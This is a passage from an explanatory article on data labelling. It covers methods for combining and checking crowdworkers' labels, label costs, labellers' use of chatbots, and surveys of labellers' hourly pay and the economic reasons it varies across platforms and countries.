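Majority voting also gives a careless labeller as much say as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each labeller is, even when nobody knows the right answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which introduced a set of videos labelled for boredom, engagement and similar states, sets out the procedure:

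1. Guess the right answer for each item from the labels it received.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and work out how often each labeller errs.
3. Work out the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

The method keeps a separate error rate for each true label, because one labeller may miss a lot of abuse while another sees it everywhere. For a comment with three labels, the probability that the true label is *k* is proportional to

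π(*k*) × θ₁(*k*) × θ₂(*k*) × θ₃(*k*)

Here π(*k*) is the share of all comments whose true label is *k*, and each θ(*k*) is the probability that a particular labeller would give the answer they gave if the true label were *k*.

Suppose labeller A is right 95 per cent of the time and labellers B and C only 60 per cent. A marks a comment as abusive, and the other two mark it as acceptable. If half of all comments are abusive, the score for "abusive" is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076, and the score for "acceptable" is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009. The comment therefore has an 89 per cent chance of being abusive, even though two of the three labellers marked it as acceptable. If only a tenth of comments were abusive, the same three answers would make the two labels about equally likely.

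Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that, for a given true label, labellers make errors independently of each other. If two people share a misconception, they may give the same wrong answers, and the method may then rate both as reliable and give them more weight. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compared the method with majority voting and found both advantages and pitfalls. Few dataset builders use the method. Among the publications where labels needed combining, Klie and colleagues found that 34 per cent used majority voting, 1 per cent used statistical methods of this type, and 46 per cent did not explain how they had combined the labels.

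### Measuring agreement

Clients also want to know how often labellers agree. The raw percentage of matching labels can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two labellers each read the same 100 comments and mark 10 as abusive, with five comments marked by both. They agree on 90 comments, but they would have agreed on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 for "acceptable" plus 0.1 × 0.1 for "abusive").

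Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two labellers in the example score (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. This counts as "moderate" on one widely used scale, but Klie and colleagues point out that such cut-offs are arbitrary. They also warn that high agreement does not prove the labels are right, since labellers can agree on a mistake.

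Even experts may agree only moderately. In a study by Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), *Who Annotates in NLP?*, 12 academics, from master's students to professors, recorded how research papers described their labelling work. At least two people read each paper, and they matched on 79 per cent of entries. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.585. They agreed well on plainly stated facts such as pay, but less well where a paper was vague and they had to interpret it. The readers then discussed their differences and called in a third person when they could not settle them.

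### What a finished label costs

At 5 cents a label, three labels for each comment cost 15 cents. Gold questions add 10 per cent, because labellers get paid for those too, and the platform adds a fee of 20 per cent. The total is

5 × 3 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 19.8 cents

So a finished label costs about 20 cents, four times what each labeller gets for one answer, and the whole order costs $19,800.

With five labellers per comment, the price rises to 33 cents. If each is right 80 per cent of the time and errs independently, the number of wrong labels falls from 10,400 to about 5,800. The client pays an extra $13,200, or nearly $3 for each mistake it avoids. The client can save money by buying two labels first and asking a third labeller only when they differ. The results are the same as with three labels every time, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree. At 80 per cent accuracy, this takes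 an average of 2.32 labels per comment, and the price drops to about 15 cents.

These prices exclude the instructions, the pilot and any work the client cannot use. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples to judge whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers discarded the answers of 23 of the 41 workers but still paid them, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate than the crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English. Experts cost far more. Kunilovskaya and colleagues estimate that their academics' time cost about €6,300 for 72 finished records, or nearly €90 each, though each record had up to 26 entries.

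### Who pays for mistakes

The researchers in the pronoun study bore the cost of bad work. Clients who can reject work, as those on Mechanical Turk could, may instead pass that cost on to labellers. Klie and colleagues advise clients to pay even the labellers they drop, unless there is compelling evidence of extensive fraud.

If a client rejects every label that loses the vote, some correct work goes unpaid. With three labellers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, 16 per cent of labels lose, and one in five of those is correct. On the news site's order, the client would refuse to pay for 48,000 labels, of which 9,600 were right. The labellers would lose $2,400 in wages, and their acceptance rates would fall.

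This calculation assumes that every comment has a right answer, but whether a remark is abusive can depend on who reads it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite studies in which labellers' demographic background affected what they found offensive and their political attitudes affected what they labelled as sexist. A labeller from the group a comment insults may notice something the other two miss, but the usual checks will record that as an error.

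Adding labellers makes the minority view more likely to disappear from the data. Suppose 30 per cent of readers would find a certain comment abusive. By majority vote, a random panel of three will label it abusive 22 per cent of the time, and a panel of five only 16 per cent. The client can avoid this by training the model on all the individual labels, so that it learns that readers are divided. Klie and colleagues mention this option for ambiguous tasks and recommend publishing the individual labels in any case.

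Another possibility is to let labellers question the categories. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) write in *Reimagining Data Work* that clients' instructions usually have so much authority that everyone treats them as correct. Yet research suggests that disagreement among labellers often reveals something missing from the instructions. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues ran workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news reports about violence against women and discussed the labels as they went. The groups aimed for a "tactical consensus" that was sufficient for the purpose, rather than agreement on everything. This approach makes sense when participants know more about the subject than the client does. It would be hard to afford at 20 cents a label, because participants need time to meet and discuss.

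### Do training and higher pay improve labels?

There is fairly good evidence that training increases agreement between labellers. Klie and colleagues cite a 2011 analysis of earlier studies, which found that labellers agreed more when their training was better and more intensive. Experts benefited too, since they may know the subject but not the project's rules. But training can also teach everyone the same mistake, which an agreement score would not reveal. The wording of instructions can introduce bias in a similar way.

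The case for higher pay is harder to judge. Klie and colleagues suggest bonuses for accurate work but warn that people may focus on whatever earns the bonus at the expense of quality. Only 4 per cent of the publications with human labelling reported any such incentive, and the researchers note that few studies have thoroughly measured the effects of any of these methods. In the pronoun study, the students cost more than the crowdworkers and did better work, but the two groups also differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of pay, a client would have to offer similar people different rates for the same task.

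### Labellers who use AI

Labellers can now use chatbots to produce plausible answers quickly. The best-known estimate of how many do so comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). Around 1 June 2023, the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words. Forty-four workers produced 46 usable summaries.

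General-purpose AI detectors did badly on this kind of text, so the researchers trained their own on summaries people had written before ChatGPT and summaries ChatGPT had written to the same instructions. Their detector was 99 per cent accurate in tests. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46 per cent) as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 (33 per cent) still counted as AI-written under a much stricter threshold. The researchers also recorded keystrokes. Five workers had typed everything themselves, and the detector classed all five of their summaries as human.

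The study was small, and even the stricter estimate ranges from 20 to 45 per cent once the margin of error is included. The researchers also deliberately chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. The Next Web later reported that up to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk's workers were using AI for their tasks, but a study of 46 medical summaries cannot support such a broad claim.

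A follow-up on the research platform Prolific gave similar results. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, set 168 people the same kind of task and estimated that about a third used AI. They then tried to discourage it among another 720 people. Asking people not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image to prevent copying cut the estimated share from 27.6 to 15.9 per cent. However, the AI-written summaries kept more of the important terms than the human ones, and people told not to use AI included fewer of those terms.

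Later studies suggest that workers' use of AI depends heavily on the platform. In summer 2025 Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged participants as suspected AI users if they copied questions and pasted in outside text, pasted in every written answer, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8 per cent of 50 participants on Prolific and 84 per cent of 49 on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm that any particular answer came from AI. All participants had approval rates above 98 per cent, so requiring a high approval rate did not prevent the suspected AI use. When the researchers blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, AI use seemed to fall, but 29 per cent of responses were useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy.

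The largest study so far found very little AI use. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions they had made since December 2022. About 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 1 per cent of the submissions involved it. Of the AI-assisted submissions, 64 per cent came from 21 people.

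This is compatible with the estimate of a third, because people may use AI for a tedious summary but answer most other questions themselves. The 1 per cent could be too low, because three quarters of the workers also regularly used other AI services, whose records the researchers did not have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. The figure is weak evidence about commercial labelling platforms, where the tasks and the pressure on workers are different.

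Clients seldom notice AI use, and those who suspect it may blame the wrong person. Sehgal and colleagues found that clients paid for 99.6 per cent of submissions that involved ChatGPT and 99.7 per cent of those that did not. Clients also paid in all 60 cases where the study had clearly banned AI and they had reached a decision. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 44 of whom had noticed AI-written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 44, however, 17 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld payment. They relied most on two signs, a writing style that resembled AI and unusually fast work. Speed seems a poor clue, because the people Xu and Malkin flagged had, if anything, taken longer than the others.

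Labellers' use of AI also undermines checks that depend on agreement. If two of three labellers ask the same chatbot about a comment, they will probably give the same answer and outvote the third, even when the chatbot is wrong. Dawid and Skene's method may then rate those two as the most reliable. Clients can cause the same problem by showing labellers a model's suggestion. In an experiment with 410 labellers, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that such suggestions shifted labels towards the model's without making people faster.

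Detectors of AI-written prose cannot check answers that consist of a single click. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, which Prolific's detector does not cover. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the client also label the items with a chatbot. Labellers then get credit for agreeing with one another only where the chatbot's labels do not already explain the agreement. The method detected low-effort cheating in real datasets, but it works only if the labellers' answers contain information that the chatbot's labels do not.

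## How much do data labellers earn per hour?

In surveys and work records since 2014, typical labellers earned between $1 and $15 an hour, with the highest figures coming from the United States. Job advertisements in late 2026 offer some doctors and lawyers several hundred dollars an hour. These figures are hard to compare because some are based only on paid time, others include unpaid time, and the advertised rates are offers rather than earnings.

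The effective hourly wage is the money a labeller receives divided by all the time worked, including unpaid time spent on searching, waiting, training and rejected tasks. Suppose a labeller does 100 tasks in an hour at 8 cents each, so the advertised rate is $8 an hour. The client rejects 10 of the tasks, which reduces the labeller's earnings to $7.20. The labeller also spent 20 minutes looking for the tasks and 10 minutes on an unpaid qualification test, so the effective wage is $7.20 for an hour and a half of work, or $4.80 an hour.

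In general, if *a* is the advertised hourly rate, *r* the share of work rejected, *h* the hours spent on tasks and *u* the unpaid hours around them, then

effective wage = *a* × (1 − *r*) × *h* / (*h* + *u*)

In the example, this is 8 × 0.9 × 1/1.5. The rejections lower the wage by a tenth, and the unpaid half hour lowers it by a third.

Waiting time is the hardest part to count. The same labeller might keep the platform open for another half hour while cooking and check now and then for new tasks. Their effective wage is $3.60 an hour if that half hour counts as work and $4.80 if it doesn't. Researchers differ on which waiting time they count as work.

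### What Mechanical Turk workers earned

The most detailed pay records come from Mechanical Turk. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) used a browser plug-in that workers had installed to measure what tasks actually paid per hour. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the plug-in logged 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers, recording when they accepted each task and when they submitted it or gave it back.

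Dividing each worker's pay by the time between accepting and finishing tasks gave a median of $1.77 an hour and a mean of $3.13. This method left out the gaps between tasks. It also counted some minutes more than once, because workers often accepted several tasks together so that nobody else could take them. Grouping tasks into working sessions, which counted overlapping minutes once and included gaps of up to a minute, raised the median to $1.99. By the first method, only 4 per cent of workers averaged more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

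About a third of all the logged task time went on tasks that workers started and then gave back unpaid, perhaps because the instructions made no sense or the page was broken. Hara and colleagues suggest that workers may also have given tasks back to avoid a rejection, which would have hurt their chances of getting other work. Rejections themselves had little effect on hourly earnings, as clients rejected only 0.6 per cent of the tasks whose outcome the plug-in recorded.

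The log probably overstates the time people lost on abandoned tasks. Half of these tasks lasted under 29 seconds, but the average was more than six minutes, so some people may have accepted a task and walked away from the computer. But the log also leaves out work done off the task page. Even the session method counts any gap of more than a minute as time off, including, for example, five minutes spent searching for the next task.

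The median counts every worker equally, including the half who earned less than $12 in total while the plug-in was running. But these casual users do not explain the low result, because the workers' combined earnings divided by their combined hours come to about $2.50 an hour, with overlaps counted once and short gaps included.

In the same records, the average client paid much more, $11.58 an hour. That figure is correct, but it averages across clients, so a client who posted one task counts as much as the client who posted 405,709. The clients who posted the most work tended to pay badly, and a worker looking for tasks would mostly have found theirs.

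The figure of $2 an hour covers other work on Mechanical Turk as well as labelling, such as surveys, transcription and looking up phone numbers. The median was $8.94 an hour, more than the minimum wage, for a group of tasks that included categorising images and rating videos or products, though about two thirds of these tasks were video ratings from one well-paid category. For a group that included transcription, photo tagging and describing images, the median was $1.26.

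### Asking workers on five platforms

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, asked workers what they earned rather than logging it. *Digital labour platforms and the future of work* (Berg, Furrer and colleagues, 2018) draws on surveys from 2015 and 2017 that together covered 3,500 workers in 75 countries. Respondents reported their earnings from crowdwork in a typical week, how many hours they spent on paid tasks, and how many they spent on unpaid work such as searching for tasks, taking tests, checking clients' reputations and doing tasks that earned them nothing. The 2017 results come from about 2,000 people.

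| Platform, 2017 | Median per paid hour | Median with unpaid time |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, US workers | $7.50 | $5.63 |
| Prolific | $4.55 | $3.56 |
| Clickworker | $3.19 | $2.13 |
| Mechanical Turk, Indian workers | $2.14 | $1.67 |
| CrowdFlower | $1.50 | $1.11 |
| Microworkers | $1.60 | $1.01 |
| All five platforms | $3.00 | $2.16 |

The averages were about 50 per cent higher than the medians, at $4.43 an hour for paid time and $3.31 with unpaid time included. A minority who earned much more than everyone else pulled up the averages, even after the researchers removed the top and bottom 1 per cent on each platform. The $4.43 average is roughly twice the median with unpaid time included.

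A summary of the World Economic Forum's *Digital Labour Platforms Impact Working Conditions. Here's How* (2020) gives an average of 20 minutes of unpaid work "every hour". That figure is consistent with the two averages if the 20 minutes are added to each paid hour, since $4.43 for 80 minutes of work is about $3.32 an hour.

Clickworker, a German platform, advertised average earnings of $9 an hour, but only 11 per cent of its workers in the survey reported earning that much for their paid time. The share fell to 7 per cent when Berg and colleagues included unpaid time.

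Prolific, which recruits people mainly for research surveys, asked clients to pay at least $6.50 an hour, but only for the time a survey took to fill in. When the German union IG Metall questioned Prolific workers, most said that each hour of paid work took slightly more than an hour to find, which would cut the $6.50 minimum to less than $3.25 an hour. Short tasks make this worse. A one-minute survey at £18 an hour pays 30 pence, so a worker has to find and qualify for 60 of them to earn £18.

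The survey found that 64 per cent of American workers on Mechanical Turk earned less than the federal minimum wage after counting unpaid time, compared with 96 per cent of the workers in the plug-in's log. Low earnings in India are unlikely to explain much of the gap, because about three quarters of the site's workers were American in 2017. The survey may overstate hourly earnings, because people may forget short searches and abandoned tasks when they estimate a typical week. The log may understate them if it includes time away from the screen, or if the most experienced workers didn't install the plug-in because they didn't need help finding better tasks. A regular American worker probably earned more than $2 an hour, but how much more is unclear.

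The median American on Mechanical Turk earned more than three times as much per hour as the median Indian. Adjusted for India's lower cost of living, the two medians were almost equal, and the average Indian worker earned more than the average American. But the Indian workers tended to have more education and experience. Among workers with similar backgrounds doing similar tasks, Americans still earned 36 per cent more after the same adjustment.

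### Recent pay in Egypt and Kenya

Mechanical Turk has closed, and CrowdFlower changed its name in 2018, so these figures are now historical. Microworkers and Clickworker were still in business in 2024, when Raymond, Neveux and colleagues posted a survey on both as a task for Egyptian workers, for *Data Work in Egypt* (2025). Between May and September 2024, 639 people completed the survey's 133 questions. On average, they earned $58.76 a month from platforms and spent 12.3 hours a week on them.

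Raymond and colleagues calculate hourly pay of $1.22. Twelve hours a week is about 53 hours in an average month, which would lower the figure to $1.10, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. They compare their result with the ILO's $4.43, which they describe as the rate for developing countries but which was the worldwide average for paid time only. The ILO's average for Africa, including unpaid time, was $1.33, which suggests that pay has stayed low rather than collapsed.

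Earnings again varied widely around the average. Nearly half of those who reported their earnings for the previous month had made less than $30, while about 4 per cent had made more than $300. Earnings also varied from month to month, and the largest group had extremely unstable incomes.

By local standards, Egyptian labellers' pay is low per month but quite good per hour. Their average monthly income from platforms was 40 per cent of the minimum wage, which was 7,000 Egyptian pounds, or about $147. The average salary in 2025 was about $195 a month. But labellers earned their platform income in little more than a quarter of a full-time month, and the survey's hourly figure is slightly above Egypt's average of $1.01.

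That hourly comparison makes the typical labeller's pay look higher than it was, because a few high earners raise the average. Someone who made $30 in a month and worked the average 53 hours earned 57 cents an hour, less than the minimum wage, which works out to about 76 cents. But some low earners presumably worked fewer hours, so their hourly pay may have been higher. The survey does show that few people could have lived on this work alone. Almost half had another job, and three quarters said they depended on platforms to pay their bills.

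Labellers also pay fees to receive their money, which can take weeks to arrive. One Egyptian described earning money on UHRS, Microsoft's labelling platform, which passed it to Clickworker. Clickworker held it for 39 days before sending it to PayPal, and it reached the worker's bank card only at the start of the next month. The card cost 120 pounds to open, about 4 per cent of the average month's platform income, plus 15 pounds every three months. Another 120 people in the survey used unofficial go-betweens in the United Arab Emirates to get their money. An effective wage should exclude all such fees, but most surveys record only what people earned before paying them.

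*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) includes a December 2025 survey of 134 data workers in Kenya. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month before tax, and about half worked 40 to 60 hours a week. A worker in both bands earned between 77 cents and $1.73 an hour. Only one of the 134 made more than $500 a month, while the national average was $540.

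The Kenyan respondents belonged to a messaging channel that a data workers' collective had set up, and they were not paid for answering. People with complaints about pay may be more likely to join such a channel, and people who have given up on the work will have left it. Half of the respondents also moderated content, and many may have been employed by outsourcing firms, whose wages need to be considered separately. The Egyptian survey has a different bias because it reached people who were on the platforms looking for tasks and had half an hour to spare for a questionnaire. It probably missed the busiest workers as well as those who had quit.

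Journalists often report pay per task instead, which can't be converted to an hourly wage without knowing how long the task takes. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five platforms, earns 5 to 25 US cents a task, according to an AFP report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). Five cents is $12 an hour if the task takes 15 seconds, but 60 cents an hour if it takes five minutes. According to the same report, Scale AI's Remotasks pays around one cent for tasks that can take hours, while Scale says its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. Both claims could be true of different tasks, but neither comes with the records of time and pay that an outsider would need to check it.

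### Pay in the United States

American labellers now report earning much more than Mechanical Turk's workers did. The 2025 survey by CWA and TechEquity found a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 over a full year. The wage figure comes from 137 of the 160 respondents and leaves out two people who reported far higher pay, though removing two answers hardly changes a median.

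Most of the workers in the sample had ordinary employment contracts with suppliers such as Telus and GlobalLogic, so they had a legal right to the minimum wage. Part-time employees earned a median of $14.60 an hour and full-time employees $21. Independent contractors, who made up about a fifth of the sample, also earned a median of roughly $21, but only 21 contractors gave a usable figure. More than half of the contractors weren't paid for training, compared with a tenth of the full-time employees.

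The $15 rate counts only paid hours, so any unpaid time lowers the effective wage. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30 per cent said they were paid when there were no tasks. For someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, three unpaid hours of waiting lower the effective wage to $13.59 an hour, and eight lower it to $11.76. Unpaid tests would reduce it further, and 53 per cent of respondents said their tests were unpaid.

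Of the 22 people who had worked out their own effective wage, 16 (73 per cent) believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point. These 22 may not be representative, because people who suspect they are underpaid have the most reason to calculate their wage.

The invitation to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* listed helping worker organisations "build worker power" as one of the survey's aims. The organisers tested the questions on union members, then spread the survey through social media and worker networks. This would tend to attract people who were unhappy with their jobs, or who cared enough about the work to want to improve it. The Alphabet Workers Union (2025), which ran the study with TechEquity, announced that poor conditions are "widespread" in American data work, but a sample of 160 volunteers cannot show how common they are. The wage figures seem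 more trustworthy, since most employees know their hourly rate. The main doubt is whether better-paid labellers stayed away.

The median labeller in the survey earned $15 an hour, twice the federal minimum wage, but many states set a higher minimum. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google through Telus, earned $14 in Missouri, where the minimum was $13.75 and due to rise to $15. The typical American employee earned about $24 an hour in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

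| | Egypt | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers' pay per hour | $1.10 to $1.22 (average) | $15 (median, paid time only) |
| Minimum wage per hour | about $0.76 | $7.25 federal, more in many states |
| Typical wage per hour | $1.01 (average) | about $24 (median) |
| Labelling income per month | $59 | about $1,900 |
| Full-time month at the minimum wage | $147 | about $1,260 federal |

American labellers earned more than ten times as much per hour as Egyptian ones, but the Americans were further behind other workers in their own country. In monthly earnings, the Egyptians were further behind, because they had much less work. The table also compares pay under different working arrangements, because most of the Americans in one survey had jobs with suppliers, while all of the Egyptians in the other came from open platforms.

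### What experts were offered in late 2026

The best recent figures for doctors, lawyers and other specialists come from job advertisements. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the job board AITraining.jobs, collects the rates that AI training platforms advertise. On 4 December 2026, it listed 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate. The median for maths and science roles open to US residents was $90 an hour. In each specialist field, the rate depended heavily on the platform.

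| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of these gaps arise because the platforms recruit in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered more than four times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The categories are also broad, so "law" could include both a senior litigator writing marking schemes and a law student checking summaries. Some individual advertisements offer even more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

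None of this measures what experts earn. AITraining.jobs is a business in the trade and has an interest in attracting applicants. Its figures cover only roles with a published rate, and platforms have more reason to publish a rate when it is high. The figures also give every advertisement equal weight, whether it is for one cardiologist or for hundreds of people to rate chatbot answers, whether the work lasts two days or a year, and whether or not anyone is hired.

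Katya, the former journalist who worked for Mercor, is an example of the last problem. The advertisement she answered promised copywriting at $45 an hour and up, and she found the pay good, according to 凤凰网. The project stopped two days after she started, while she was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Two eight-hour days at $45 would come to $720. If the interview, paperwork and monitoring software had taken four unpaid hours, her effective wage would still have been $36 an hour, far above anything in the surveys. But she could not tell how many hours of this work she would get.

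Mercor's total payments suggest that many of its contractors work few hours or earn well below the headline rates. The Star reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of about $133 each, though Mercor's own publicity may have shaped these figures. A contractor paid $90 an hour would earn that average in about an hour and a half. The average could equally come from a few experts who work long days at high rates and many others who earn almost nothing.

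## Why is pay so low for some labellers and so high for others?

Skill explains why a cardiologist earns more from labelling than someone who outlines pedestrians, but people with similar skills also earn very different amounts. Americans on Mechanical Turk earned 36 per cent more than Indians with similar backgrounds for similar tasks, even after adjusting for living costs, and one platform's median rate for legal work is seven times another's. Pay also depends on how readily labellers leave a client that pays badly, what other work they can get, and how much they know about a client before they start.

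### Monopsony power

A buyer of labour has monopsony power when it can pay workers less than their work is worth to it without losing many of them. The textbook example is a town with a single mine. How little the buyer can pay depends on the elasticity of labour supply, *e*, which is the percentage change in the labour it attracts when it changes pay by 1 per cent.

Suppose an hour of labelling is worth *v* to a client that pays *w* for it. If the client raises pay by 1 per cent, it spends an extra 1 per cent of *w* on every hour it was already buying. It also attracts *e* per cent more hours and gains *v* − *w* on each of them. The client does best where the cost and the gain are equal, so that *w* = *e*(*v* − *w*). Rearranging this gives the share of the work's value that the worker receives:

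*w*/*v* = *e*/(1 + *e*)

If *e* is 4, the worker gets 4/5 of the value, or 80 per cent. If *e* is 0.1, the worker gets 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent. For work worth $20 an hour, the worker gets $16 in the first case and $1.82 in the second.

Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated the elasticity *e* for Mechanical Turk in two ways. The first used a large collection of task listings from the site. Well-paid tasks are often harder, which puts workers off. To separate the effect of pay from that of difficulty, the researchers used machine learning to predict each task's pay, and how quickly workers would take it, from its listing. They then checked whether tasks that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted. The second estimate used five earlier experiments in which researchers had set pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity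 of around 0.1. A client facing that elasticity could halve its pay and still attract 93 per cent as much labour.

A small pay rise may attract few extra workers, even on a site with many clients where workers could switch from one to another with a click. The model in the *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018) offers one explanation. In the model, each task reaches a limited number of workers, who decide whether to take it without thinking ahead, based partly on its pay and partly on personal preference. If preference matters much more than pay, a small rise changes few workers' decisions.

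Workers may also give little thought to how much they earn per hour. In *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, Horton and Chilton (2010) paid 92 Mechanical Turk workers to click back and forth between two bars on a screen. The bars were further apart for some workers, so a round of ten clicks took them about 11 seconds instead of six, for the same pay. Both groups did about 20 rounds on average, even though the slower group earned little more than half as much per hour. With so few workers, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

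The 9 per cent is calculated from Dube and colleagues' measurements of how workers responded to pay. They did not measure what the labels were worth to clients, so the figure is not a measurement of the share labellers receive. The formula gives that share only if clients know the elasticity and cut pay as far as is profitable, and many clients on Mechanical Turk clearly didn't. The average client paid $11.58 an hour. If that were 9 per cent of the work's value, an hour of small online tasks would have been worth $127.

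The result is also very sensitive to the elasticity. Horton and Chilton's own estimate, for a worker offered the median acceptable wage, was 0.43, which would give workers 30 per cent of the value instead of 9 per cent. Estimates for ordinary labour markets vary even more. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) reports a median of about 14 from one method, which implies that workers get 93 per cent, and much lower elasticities from another. Dube and colleagues' work is good evidence that clients on Mechanical Turk could cut pay a lot before workers avoided their tasks, but it does not show how much of the value workers lost.

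The estimate also applies to individual tasks on an open marketplace. People who accept lower pay today may leave the site after a few months, which would make the elasticity higher in the long run. But a platform with its own crowd sets all the rates, so a labeller who wants better pay has to find another platform and qualify there.

### Weak alternatives and worldwide competition

The lowest wage a person will accept, which economists call the reservation wage, depends on what else they could do with their time. People can do most labelling anywhere with a computer and an internet connection, so clients can buy it where workers have the worst alternatives.

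Venezuela is the best-studied example. Bot Populi reports that cheap labour and good digital infrastructure led many platforms to start recruiting there when the economic crisis began in 2014. Some labellers worked on laptops that the government had given to schoolchildren. *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work*, by the sociologist Julián Posada, draws on interviews between February and August 2021 with 38 labellers, most of them in Venezuela, who worked on three platforms. Prices in Venezuela rose by about 3,000 per cent in 2020. Melba, who had retired from the state oil company, had a monthly pension worth about $1, which would not buy half a dozen eggs.

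The platforms paid in US dollars, from 30 cents per 1,000 tasks to a few dollars for a single one. At the lowest rate, a labeller who did one task a second would earn $1.08 an hour, so an hour's work could bring in as much as Melba's pension did in a month. Most of the households got most or all of their income from the platforms. Posada found the interviewees mainly through online groups for labellers, so they may have been more committed to the work than most.

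Payment records from another project support the interviews. Scale AI's Remotasks ran a scheme for Venezuelans from March 2020 to April 2021 that offered training, bonuses and a minimum hourly wage. In *How do platforms pay data workers?*, Posada, Quijano and Tubaro analysed Remotasks' data on everyone who took part. The workforce grew steadily during 2020, and for many people the work went from a sideline to their main source of income. Participation then fell in 2021, partly because conditions on the scheme had worsened. Some labellers therefore left when the terms got worse, even in a collapsed economy, which is another reason to doubt that an elasticity of 0.1 holds over months.

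When workers have few better options, pay can stay low even if no client has monopsony power. If more people want to label for $1 an hour than there is work for, they will compete for it, and pay will stay near $1 however many clients there are. Online work does seem to have a surplus of workers, since by one estimate only about one in twelve registered profiles had ever obtained work. A client with monopsony power pays less than the labour is worth, so it could raise pay and still gain from every hour. By contrast, if competition has passed the savings on to clients and their customers as cheaper labels, higher pay would lead clients to buy fewer of them. The research on Venezuela can't separate the effect of monopsony power from that of workers' poor alternatives, and both may keep pay low.

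Labellers also do not all compete in a single worldwide market. Those Posada interviewed said their rates depended partly on where they lived, whereas full worldwide competition would make the same task pay the same everywhere. Poverty abroad cannot fully explain why Americans accepted less than their own minimum wage on Mechanical Turk. Some were probably filling spare minutes at home, and others may have been unable to take a job with fixed hours.

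### What labellers know about clients

Clients on Mechanical Turk could keep the work they rejected, and workers had no right of appeal. Amazon gave workers no way to rate clients, so many relied on Turkopticon, a separate site where workers reviewed clients. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2020), Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov used the site to test how much such information was worth.

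In their first experiment, Benson and colleagues set up 36 client accounts on Mechanical Turk. They gave some accounts between eight and 12 good reviews on Turkopticon, gave others as many bad ones, and left the rest without any. Clients with good reviews recruited workers about 50 per cent faster than those without reviews and twice as fast as those with bad ones. The researchers used Horton and Chilton's elasticity to calculate that a client with bad reviews would have had to offer nearly three times the pay to recruit as quickly as one with good reviews.

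They also tested whether the reviews were accurate. One research assistant picked tasks at random from real clients with good, bad or no reviews, and another did the tasks without knowing the clients' reviews. The advertised pay per task was the same on average, but the effective hourly wage was 40 per cent higher with well-reviewed clients, because their tasks took less time and these clients were less likely to reject the work.

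When Turkopticon's servers crashed, badly reviewed clients were largely unaffected, presumably because their workers had never checked the reviews. Among well-reviewed clients, workers moved from those that had posted little work before to those they already knew. So without reviews, a new client that treated workers well had trouble proving it.

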